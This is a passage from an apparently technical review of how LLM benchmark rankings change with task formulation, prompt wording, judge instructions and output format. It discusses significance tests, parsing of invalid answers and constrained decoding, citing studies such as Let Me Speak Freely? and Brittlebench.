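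The difference can be large. In the test of clinical diagnosis, Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% as released and 42.3% after Wang and Heckel's procedure. A hospital that planned to adapt a model to its own records would learn more from the second score, but one that planned to use the model as released would get the first, even if unfamiliarity with the format caused some of the wrong diagnoses.

A more practical obstacle is access. Ordinary fine-tuning requires the model's parameters or a tuning service from its developer, and soft prompts require access to the vectors inside the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, and argue that the providers are at fault. Evaluators still cannot apply the method to those providers' models, and these studies rank only models with public parameters.

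The extra computing time is more manageable. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel's procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, and conventional fine-tuning took about 32 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed. The rankings do agree across a broad mix of models, but much less among models of similar size.

### Agreement between benchmarks and between formulations

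Higher agreement between benchmarks does not show that rankings would agree across formulations of one benchmark. Most of the 24 benchmarks use multiple choice, and only NQ-Open and GSM8K require the model to write an answer. Rankings could agree across multiple-choice tests and still change when models must produce a timeline.

The closest comparison is in mathematics, where GSM8K requires a written solution and MathQA is multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues found that tau between the two rankings rose from 0.55 to 0.84 with training. Wang and Heckel, who used a different method and different models, found that the rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.91. The two benchmarks contain different problems, but it is encouraging that both kinds of training brought the rankings closer together. The subject may matter more than the answer format, since tau between GSM8K and NQ-Open, which both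 require written answers, reached only 0.62 after training.

A direct test would put the same questions in several formulations, train every model on each one and compare the rankings. Applied to T5 and Flan-T5, it could show whether familiarity with the format caused their ranking to reverse. Zhan and colleagues' comparison of output formats and Roccabruna and colleagues' work on event ordering came close to this design. In both, some models still changed order between formulations after training.

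## Whether ranking changes are real or noise

The case for using several formulations depends on how often changing the formulation really reorders models. If most reversals are noise from a small test, one fixed formulation is enough and the others only add work. Evaluators therefore need to know under what condition two models change order, and whether an observed change is larger than chance would produce.

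### When two models change order

In the additive model, A's lead over B is the difference in their model effects plus the difference in their interactions. With two formulations, each model's two interactions add up to zero, because they are deviations from that model's average result. If the difference in interactions is *I* under the first formulation, it is therefore −*I* under the second:

A's lead under formulation 1 = *M* + *I*

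A's lead under formulation 2 = *M* − *I*

Here *M* is the difference in model effects, which is A's average lead. The two leads have opposite signs only if *I* is larger than *M* in absolute value. In the invented example where the order reversed, *M* was 4 and *I* was 10.

Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, prove a rougher rule. Two models cannot change order between evaluation setups if A's lead in the first setup is larger than the total number of points by which the two scores move, up or down. For example, a 10-point lead is safe if one score moves by 3 points and the other by 4. A lead smaller than the total may still hold. In the invented example where both models lost 20 points on the timeline, the total of 40 was above A's 10-point lead, but A stayed ahead because both scores fell by the same amount.

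Both rules apply to true scores, but evaluators have only measured scores, which contain error. If two models are equally good under both formulations, chance determines which one leads under each, and the leader changes in half of all comparisons. A ranking with many near-ties will therefore show many reversals even if the formulation has no effect.

### A paired test on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the gap between them depends only on the items that exactly one of them gets right. McNemar's test uses this fact. Let *a* be the number of items that only A gets right and *b* the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss, and the difference *a* − *b* has a standard deviation of √(*a* + *b*). The test statistic is

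*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

If the models are equally good, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Evaluators usually call a gap significant when *z* is outside that range.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and A leads by 2 points on NLI while B leads by 2 points on the timeline. Each gap is 20 items, but its weight depends on how often the models disagree:

| Items only one model gets right | Leader's share | *z* | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
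|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2.58 | 1% |
| 104 | 62 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 200 | 110 | 1.41 | 16% |

If the models disagree on 60 items under each formulation, both gaps are significant and the reversal is real. If they disagree on 200, neither gap is significant, and the evaluator should report a tie under both formulations.

Even in that second case, the formulation may have a demonstrable effect. A's lead changed by 4 points, or 40 items. If the disagreements under the two formulations are unrelated, their variances add up to 400, which gives a standard deviation of 20 items and a *z* of 2.0. This is evidence that the formulation affects the gap between the models, but it does not show which model is better under either formulation. To show a reversal, the evaluator would need a significant gap under each formulation, in opposite directions.

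Readers can use the same reasoning to check published scores that lack per-item results. The standard error of a paired gap is largest when the models disagree on every item, and it is then at most 1/√*n* for *n* items. Any gap above 1.96/√*n* is therefore significant, however often the models agree. This threshold is about 20 points for 100 items, 6.2 for 1,000 and 2 for 10,000. If the models disagree on a fifth of the items, it falls to about 9, 2.8 and 0.9 points.

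McNemar's test assumes that items are independent and that each is scored right or wrong. For scores such as F1, or for many questions about the same text, evaluators can use a paired bootstrap instead. A program thousands of times draws documents at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gap between the models. The evaluator declares a tie if the middle 95% of these gaps includes zero. In TimeSET, the program would draw from the 40 articles, because errors on event pairs from the same article are related.

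Testing many pairs of models also produces false alarms. Seven models form 21 pairs, so about one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all seven were equally good. Corrections such as Holm's method reduce these false alarms by using a stricter significance threshold.

All these tests account only for noise from the choice of items. The prompt wording stays fixed, so a gap that is significant on 10,000 items may disappear when the evaluator rephrases the question. An evaluator has to try several wordings of each formulation before attributing a reversal to the formulation.

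### Hundreds of wordings for one task

Changing a task's formulation always changes its wording, so if wording alone can reverse a ranking, a change of formulation can too. Studies of wording therefore give a lower bound on how much formulation can affect rankings, though a particular change of formulation may leave the order intact.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions and then removed faulty versions by hand. This left about 240 wordings per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. They measured agreement among the model rankings from different wordings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such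 as finding a rhyme, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder ones.

In one of the harder tasks, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the two wordings whose rankings agreed least. They tested each wording on only 100 samples, where a gap of several points between two models can easily be due to chance. The 175 wordings also form more than 15,000 pairs, so some would disagree strongly even if wording had little effect.

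They also report a Friedman test, a significance test based on ranks, which found differences in performance between wordings on 21 of the 25 tasks. Those differences need not change the ranking of the models. A comparison of two Flan-T5 models is more relevant. When the researchers replaced "excludes" with "lacks", the performance of the large version fell by 28% on average, while that of the even larger XL version rose by 46%. This interaction between model and wording could reverse a small lead.

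### From first place to sixth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar changes in rank in *Instance-level Randomization*, which compared seven models on HellaSwag under nine settings that differed in the demonstrations, option labels or task description. Qwen2.5-7B ranged from first place to sixth. The test again had only about 100 questions. The settings may have caused the changes in rank on those questions, but another 100 questions might produce a different order.

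Li and colleagues ran significance tests on differences between runs of the same model, not between models. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight sets of demonstrations on each of three benchmarks and compared each model's best run with its worst. These runs differed by 7 to 12 points, and every difference was significant at the 5% level. However, picking the best and worst of eight runs makes a significant result much more likely, and a change in one model's score does not show that it overtook another model.

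Their formula for the probability of a reversal is more useful here. Let *δ* be the true difference between two models, *σ*<sub>A</sub> and *σ*<sub>B</sub> the standard deviations of their scores across settings, and *ρ* the correlation between those scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that a single setting puts the models in the wrong order is

P(reversal) = Φ(−|*δ*| / √(*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*ρσ*<sub>A</sub>*σ*<sub>B</sub>))

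where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Suppose one model is better by 2 points and both scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is typical of the results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. If the models respond to settings independently, the wrong one leads 32% of the time. If their responses have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 15%. If they respond identically, there is no interaction and the order never changes. Li and colleagues found mostly low correlations between models when they varied the demonstrations, and a clearly negative one between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B.

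Some effects are too large to attribute to a small sample. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters to separate the demonstrations in the prompt and changed nothing else. On MMLU, this moved the scores of three small models by 18 to 29 points, and the choice of character could put any of the compared models first. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?", although part of this gap may come from answers that the scoring program could not read. The size of a wording effect depends heavily on which details the evaluator changes. Messing's four wordings moved accuracy on MMLU by less than two points.

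### A reversal with a known cause

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* gives one of the clearest cases of a real reversal. Its main experiment tested seven models on five sets of multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers created 48 formats by combining four kinds of option labels, four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the options so that a bias toward one position could not affect the results.

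On A-OKVQA, a dataset of 1,145 questions, LLaVA-OV moved from second-to-last place to first when the labels changed from "(a)" to "A." and commas replaced the line breaks between options. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats, which cannot be chance with that many questions.

The researchers traced much of the effect to how models divide text into tokens. Some models merge the opening bracket and the letter into a single token, so the answer letter never appears as a separate token in the prompt. In formats where this happened, LLaVA-OV scored 31 points lower on average and LLaVA-1.5 43 points lower, while Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing. Because merged tokens lower only some models' scores, changing the format can reverse the ranking.

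Other reversals in the study are less certain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 formats on V\*Bench, a dataset of 192 questions. The larger model's average lead was 3 points, or about six questions. In the other two pairs, the larger model led by more than 10 points on average and stayed ahead in all 48 formats.

The study's significance test estimates how much each kind of label, punctuation and separator raises or lowers accuracy in general, after allowing for differences between models and datasets. Some effects were significant, such as a loss of 6 points from double brackets. But the test has no term for an interaction between model and format, so it cannot show which reversals are real.

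### Uneven damage and changed rankings

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested small changes to the prompts of eight benchmarks, including typos, split words, extra quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and paraphrases. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

That figure counts any change in the order, including a swap between two nearly equal models. Six ranked models form five neighbouring pairs. If each pair had an 18% chance of swapping, independently of the others, the order would change in 63% of cases, even though most pairs kept their order. MÖVE also found most movement in the crowded middle of its ranking.

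Without demonstrations, Spearman's rho between the rankings before and after the change was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks or line breaks. The reversal condition explains the difference. In the worst case for each model, changes to words lowered the six models' scores by between 7.1 and 9.4 points on average. Adding characters around the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's score by 5.4 points and Llama3.1-8B's by 21.6. The changes to words hurt some models more than the added characters did, but they reordered the models less because the drops were more even.

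Romanou and colleagues also report that changes in the prompt accounted for about half the variance in most open models' right and wrong answers, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. They ran each version once, so these shares include any randomness in the models' answers and are upper bounds on the prompt's effect. Even a large share may leave a ranking unchanged. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly under every wording. All the variance would then come from answers to the same item changing between wordings, but the score would typically vary by only 1.6 percentage points, because gains on some items cancel losses on others.

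### Rewording the judge's instructions

Evaluators often have a language model, called a judge, grade free-form answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five wordings of the judge's prompt while keeping the evaluated models' prompts the same. Any change in rank therefore comes from the scoring and is not evidence that models respond differently to new wordings or formulations.

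They ranked four models on five tasks and compared the rankings under different judge prompts:

| Task for the judge | Average Kendall's tau | Rank positions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% |
| Quality of summaries, SummEval | 0.64 | 40.0% |
| MT-Bench prompt, persona dialogues | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10.0% |
| MT-Bench prompt, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0.0% |

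On SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to fourth. The MT-Bench prompt, which has the judge rate the general quality of a reply, produced no reversals on DailyDialog but some on the persona dialogues.

Subasic and colleagues found that model rankings tended to be more stable where judges were less consistent. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how consistently judges graded individual answers across the five wordings. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Averaged over judges, it was 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the MT-Bench prompt. Ranking stability probably followed a different pattern because the four models were nearly equal on SQuAD v2 and further apart on DailyDialog. The researchers used 100 samples per task, averaged over three subsets, and did not test whether the gaps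 between models were significant. The tau of 0.18 may therefore mostly reflect ties.

### Rescoring fixed answers

Lu and colleagues separate reversals from ties most carefully. They define an evaluation contract as five choices, which are the scoring function, the version of the correct answers, the confidence threshold for counting a prediction, the output format and the language of the prompt. An evaluator can change any of the first three and rescore the same predictions. Changing the output format or the language requires new answers from the model, so those two choices can also change what the model does.

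Their main test was relation extraction, in which a system reads a document and lists facts such as who works for which company. They compared how much better each system did on facts within one sentence than on facts spread over several. Most of the systems were specialised classifiers, not chatbots. Across 21 pairs of systems, changing one part of the contract reversed the pair's order in 13 of 57 checks.

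Ten of the 13 reversals came from the same change, replacing a fixed threshold of 0.5 with the one each system was designed to use. Some systems' scores are not probabilities, and the 0.5 threshold lowered F1 by 47 to 61 points for one family of these systems. Lu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the ten reversals as independent discoveries. The other three came from a revised set of correct answers, which added many facts that the first annotators had missed. Changing the scoring function caused no reversals.

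Revising the answers produced three reversals, but the gap between the systems changed significantly in only one. In that case, the first system led by 0.031 under the old answers (95% interval from 0.017 to 0.046) and trailed by 0.005 under the revised ones (95% interval from 0.019 behind to 0.009 ahead). The gap changed by 0.036, but the systems are statistically tied under the revised answers, so the reversal doesn't show that the other system is better.

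Lu and colleagues propose averaging each system's standardised scores over several contracts and declaring a tie when the paired bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero. They tried this on machine translation systems from a 2019 competition, using three scoring functions. Changing the scoring function caused 14 reversals, all between systems that the method declared tied. In another experiment, 88 of 990 pairs of relation extraction systems changed order when annotators corrected the answers, and all 88 were ties by this kind of test.

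A user who treats every declared tie as equality may overlook a better system. For German to English, the method declared 56 of 120 pairs tied, but at least one of the scoring functions found a significant difference in 37 of them (66%). For Chinese to English, the same was true of 22 of the 25 tied pairs (88%). Lu and colleagues call these false ties, although nobody knows which of the pairs truly differ. The method also missed many reversals elsewhere, covering 73% of those in later translation data and only 3 of the 13 in the main test.

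### Reversals between whole formulations

Reversals that survive a significance test tend to have large gaps in both directions and involve a format that handicaps only some models. Lee and colleagues' comparison of letter and cloze formats includes a reversal between whole formulations. With ten demonstrations on HellaSwag, Qwen3-4B-Base led Llama-3.1-8B by 28.4 points with letters and trailed it by 6.2 with cloze. Both gaps are well above the 2-point limit for 10,000 questions, although a different wording of the letter prompt might change the result.

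The event-ordering results of Roccabruna and colleagues probably include real reversals as well. GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B changed places, with a lead of 17.4 points under one formulation and 9.7 under the other. With 500 independent event pairs, any accuracy gap above 8.8 points would be significant. But F1 differs slightly from accuracy, and pairs from the same article are not independent, so a firm answer would require a bootstrap over articles. The reversal between Llama 2 7B and 13B is less certain, because the 13B model led by only 5.5 points with labels.

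For T5 and Flan-T5 on TimeSET, a test would need both models' scores on each article, under several wordings of each formulation.

The way options were labelled may also have distorted the evidence from questions about images. The rankings from multiple choice and free answers agreed least on A-OKVQA, which normally labels its options "(a)", a style that some models handle badly. Three of the seven models gained 41 to 65 points there when the researchers switched to a format that had worked well for those models on another dataset. If the comparison with free answers used the usual labels, much of the disagreement may come from the brackets rather than from the difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

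Evidence on current models is even more limited. DelegationBench measured a disposition, ClinEdge had only six cases, and the chatbots in the news study stayed in the same order. None of these experiments shows one current model significantly ahead of another in one formulation and significantly behind it in a second, on the same questions.

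## Whether failing the output format is failing the task

Some of the largest reversals so far involve answers that the scoring program could not read. These reversals are evidence about ability only if an unreadable answer is a failure at the task itself. Suppose an evaluator asks for the bookstore timeline as a JSON list, so that the right answer is ["visited", "went", "bought"]. One model writes a valid list in the wrong order. Another gets the order right but leaves out the closing bracket. A third writes "Here is the timeline:" before a perfect list, and the parser, the part of the scoring program that finds the answer in a reply, may miss it. A strict program gives all three models zero, although only the wrong order shows a failure to understand the story.

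### Right answers that the parser misses

Tam, Wu and colleagues compared two parsers on solutions to GSM8K's mathematical word problems, as part of a larger study of output formats, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). The prompt asked the models to finish with "The final answer is" and a number. One parser accepted only that exact phrase, while the other was a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, that read the reply and picked out the answer. The scores, in percent, were:

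| Model | Exact phrase | Language model as parser | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 82.5 | 86.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4 | 85.8 | 18.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 46.9 | 55.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 75.5 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8 | 69.3 | 43.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |

LLaMA drops from third place to fifth because GPT-3.5 and Gemini had often solved the problem but phrased the last line differently.

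A language model also makes mistakes as a parser. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rescored some of the LLaMA answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded on another task, which was to join the last letters of four names. The share of answers marked correct was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model, and 61% with a few hand-written patterns that also accepted replies such as "AAA R" for AAAR. But Kurt wrote those patterns after looking at the answers, so they might work less well on another model's replies.

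Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the apparent sensitivity of models to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the results by conventional automatic rules and again with a language model as judge, then averaged Spearman's rho between the model rankings from each pair of templates. For five benchmarks they could do both, and on the same models the averages were:

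| Benchmark | Models | Automatic rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result on MATH supports their argument well. Its rules recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and they gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The first three rows are harder to interpret because the formulation changes along with the scoring. On these multiple-choice benchmarks, the automatic rule compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge scored an answer that the model had written. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the models write their answers.

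Results still vary somewhat with the prompt template under lenient scoring. When people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Subasic and colleagues found that rewording a judge's instructions can also change how models rank.

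### Counting, dropping or repairing invalid answers

Even with a better parser, evaluators must decide how to score answers that really are invalid. Suppose two models each write 100 timelines. All of model A's are valid, and 70 are right. Model B writes 80 valid timelines, of which 60 are right, and 20 invalid ones. When only the notation of the invalid ones is repaired, 6 of them have the right order.

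| Treatment of invalid answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Drop | 70% | 75% |
| Repair | 70% | 66% |

B wins only if the evaluator drops its invalid answers, because most of them were wrong as well as badly formatted. If 15 of the 20 had been right, repairing their format would also have given B 75%, and B would have won.

Even without repairing any invalid answers, the evaluator knows that B's accuracy is between 60%, if they are all wrong, and 80%, if they are all right. A's 70% is inside that range, so the ranking depends on how the invalid answers are handled. If A had scored 85%, B could not have come out ahead unless the content of its answers was changed. The range is too wide to be useful when most answers are invalid, as with GPT-6-Luna's tables for the longest stories in the test by Sakhawat and colleagues.

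Long, Ngoc and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, propose an estimate that needs no repair:

estimated true score = systematic score × 100 / *FI*

The systematic score gives credit only to answers that are both valid and right, and *FI* is the percentage of answers that follow the format. Dividing the score by *FI* gives 60 × 100/80 = 75% for model B, which is its accuracy on valid answers alone. The estimate is accurate only if the invalid answers are right about as often as the valid ones. That is doubtful when a long or confusing article causes both format errors and wrong answers, as it might have for B.

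Long and colleagues call an estimate reliable if enough answers are valid. With *f* for the valid share, *n* for the number of answers, *ε* for the acceptable margin of error, *s* for the standard deviation of the scores on valid answers and *v* for a critical value of about 2, the condition is

*f* ≥ 1 / (1 + *n*(*ε*/(*vs*))²)

This is the usual margin of error for a random sample from a finite set, so it accounts for chance in which answers were valid, but not for a tendency for the invalid ones to be worse. A margin of 5 points requires 75% of model B's answers to be valid, and 80% are, so its estimate passes the test even though it is 9 points too high.

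Long and colleagues applied the method to four models, 15 formats and eight tasks, and 78.3% of the estimates met the condition. Large differences between formats remained after the adjustment. Mistral-7B had an estimated accuracy of 58.7% when it answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and 4.2% when it had to write out the option. If a model never follows a format, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers set the estimate to zero. This treats never following the format as failing the task completely, which the method was meant to avoid.

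They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 6,500 practice questions covering seven ways of marking the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets. The share of valid answers on MMLU rose from 73% to 99.6%, and the standard deviation of the estimated scores across the seven formats fell from about 15 points to less than 1. Most of the original differences therefore came from unfamiliar notation, as people who favor training every model on the format before testing it would expect.

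Models have changed rank depending on whether evaluators counted badly formatted replies as wrong or repaired them first. In the study by Tam and colleagues, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K were broken, and it scored 23.4% against LLaMA-3-8B's 48.9%. When Claude was asked to reformat the broken replies from both models, its own score rose by 44.8 points and LLaMA's by 14.5, which put Claude ahead by about 68% to 63%. Claude may also have corrected some of the content, so an evaluator who wants to repair only the format should use a converter that cannot see the question.

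### How models come to write structured answers

The simplest way to get structured output is to describe the format in the prompt. However, the model may not follow the description, and it may cut its reasoning short because it has to solve the problem and follow the format in the same reply.

Constrained decoding enforces the format. Before the model writes each token, a program blocks every token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the rules require an opening brace, the model has to write one, even if it gave the brace a very low probability. The model can therefore end up writing a kind of reply it would rarely produce without the constraint. If the required structure puts the answer before the explanation, the model also has to answer before it has reasoned.

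A third method lets the model answer in ordinary prose, then makes a second request to convert the answer to the required format. This leaves the reasoning unconstrained, but the conversion takes extra computation and can introduce errors. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) combine free reasoning and constrained output in a single reply by applying the constraints only after the model produces a certain token.

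### The 2024 results and the rebuttal

Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine prompt variants for each. The table compares plain text with JSON that the prompt requested but did not enforce, on GSM8K and on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses:

| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, JSON | Diagnosis, text | Diagnosis, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
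| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 33.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | 22.9 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |

"Let Me Speak Freely?" concludes that format restrictions harm reasoning but can help classification by narrowing the choice of answers. Malformed JSON explains much of Claude's drop in score, but it doesn't explain every drop. On the last-letter task, LLaMA's score fell from 70.1% to 28.0% when it had to answer in JSON, although only 0.15% of its replies could not be parsed.

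Their most striking result, a fall in GPT-3.5's score on the last-letter task from 56.7% to 1.8% in JSON mode, has a different explanation. JSON mode makes the reply valid JSON, but every reply put the answer before the reasoning, so the model could not use the reasoning to reach its answer.

Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that makes tools for structured output, objected that the prompts were not comparable. The only instruction about output in one JSON-mode prompt was "You must use the tool", with no mention of JSON, the required fields or what the tool was. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the format with a worked example, and reran the three reasoning tasks on LLaMA-3-8B. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured on all three: 78% to 77%, 77% to 73%, and 44% to 41%. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so its 4-point lead is six answers and could be luck. The rerun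 is good evidence that using JSON need not lower scores much, but weak evidence for Kurt's claim that structure improves performance.

### Retests on newer models

*The Format Tax* separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. When a reply broke the format, the researchers still searched it for the answer, so the scores mostly reflect reasoning. The six open-weight models averaged 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% but recovered none of the lost accuracy. The loss may come from shorter reasoning, since 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text ones. Answering in free text first and converting to the format afterwards raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in only 2.

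Enforcing an output format can greatly lower a particular model's score. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4-nano scored 88.9% and GPT-5-nano 88.2% with free text. When the researchers enforced XML, GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano 29.5%, because GPT-5.4-nano filled the answer field with statements that it would solve the problem instead of a solution. It did not have this problem with enforced JSON, so a ranking based on enforced XML would have badly misrepresented its mathematical ability.

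In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, who also wrote *Thinking Before Constraining*, prove that constrained decoding does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. They start from the probability *P* that the model writes the right answer in the right form without the constraint. At each step, some share of the model's probability falls on permitted tokens. If *Z* is the product of these shares along the right answer, the constraint changes the answer's probability from *P* to *P*/*Z*. Since *Z* cannot exceed 1, the right answer never becomes less likely.

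The proof assumes that a right answer in the wrong form counts as wrong. Suppose a model's replies would be distributed like this without a constraint:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 40% | 20% |
| Prose | 35% | 5% |

A constraint that blocks prose from the first token leaves only the JSON replies, two thirds of which are correct. Under strict scoring, accuracy rises from 40% to 67%, as the theorem requires. If correct prose answers also counted, accuracy would fall from 75% to 67%. The theorem therefore holds for a user who needs JSON, but it does not establish whether the constraint hides some of the model's ability.

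In one study of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompts and formats were the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that also limited the content, such as requiring the answer to have exactly four letters. Such a rule gives the model information about the answer, so a fair comparison has to give it to every model.

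### Two leading models change places

A test on radiology requests produced a reversal between much stronger models. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints*, gave five models 100 short requests for a scan. The models had to choose between CT and MRI, the body region, the use of contrast dye, and the urgency. The share of requests with all four right was:

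| Model | Free answer | Structured answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 66% |

With 100 cases, GPT-5-Thinking's 23-point lead on free answers is statistically significant however many cases only one of the two models got right. Gemini's 13-point lead on structured answers is significant only if there were fewer than 44 such cases. That number can't be determined from the published totals, so Gemini's lead may be luck.

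Besides changing the notation, the structured version also made the models choose from fixed lists, including one of 31 body regions, whereas radiologists judged whether the free answers were acceptable. GPT-5-Thinking fell from 100% to 85% on the region and from 95% to 78% on contrast, but did not fall on urgency. Its losses may therefore come from fitting a sensible choice into the hospital's categories, which a model would have to do to automate the scheduling.

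### Choosing a format on practice data

Output format also matters when the task is to extract information. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on three benchmarks for named entity recognition and four for slot filling, which means finding details in spoken requests, such as the destination and date of a trip. The models returned their answers as JSON, XML or simple pairs of names and values. The choice of format changed F1 by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and the dataset. Because the evaluators used fixed parsers, these differences can reflect broken output as well as missed details.

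Lepagnol and colleagues propose choosing the format for each model and dataset pair on a small part of the development data, separate from the test questions. A small sample cannot reliably identify the better of two formats that differ by 2 points, but a wrong choice loses only those 2 points. A 46-point difference is visible even in a few dozen examples. The procedure takes little enough compute to run for every model.

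### Format as part of the job

For a company that feeds a model's output into other software, an answer the software cannot read is a failed answer. The company should test the whole system it plans to run, including any constraints and repairs, and count whatever is still unreadable as wrong. If the system has no repair step, model A from the invented example is better by 10 points, even though B sometimes identified the right order without producing a readable answer.

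Software can detect a missing bracket immediately and request the output again, but a valid timeline with events in the wrong order passes unnoticed. Constrained decoding removes only the failures that are easy to detect. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore score structural validity and content accuracy separately. A combined score would hide from a buyer whether a model's problem is its structure or its content.

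When an evaluation is meant to measure temporal understanding, requiring a specific notation also tests whether the model can follow that notation. A missing bracket is not evidence that a model misread the order of events, so evaluators should not present a ranking that depends on brackets as a ranking of temporal understanding. They can let every model answer freely, convert all the answers with the same tool, and report how many were invalid before conversion.

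Whether to count format failures as task failures matters most for long structured answers, where one error can invalidate the whole answer. If a model makes formatting errors independently on 1% of the events in a timeline, 93% of its seven-event timelines will be intact, but only 67% of its forty-event timelines will be. In an NLI version of the same task, each formatting error would lose only one vote.

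Some errors are both formatting errors and task errors. For example, a timeline that lists "went" twice and omits "bought" can be valid JSON, but it doesn't give a complete order. A converter could repair it only by deciding where "bought" belongs, which is the model's task. Evaluators who forgive formatting errors should therefore still count this timeline as wrong, and they should write down such rules before seeing which models benefit.

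## Whether one capability lies behind the formulations

Anyone who claims that a formulation misranks two models assumes that the models have some ability on which a better test would rank them correctly. An evaluator who forgives a missing bracket makes a similar assumption, that the error hides something else worth measuring. Models may have one ability to order events, which each formulation reveals more or less well. Alternatively, judging a statement about two events and writing out a timeline may be different abilities that happen to concern the same events. When T5 and Flan-T5 changed places, at least one formulation ranked them wrongly if there is only one ability, but every formulation may have been right if there are several.

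### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is" still knows the rule. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, looked for a similar distinction in language models. For the direct measurement, they give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. For the metalinguistic prompt, they quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered the prompt perfectly would give each verb the same probability as in the direct measurement.

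Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 family on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, using one direct measurement of the model's probabilities and three prompts for each task. The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The prompted answers also agreed less with the direct ones as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, in which case a failed prompt would not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

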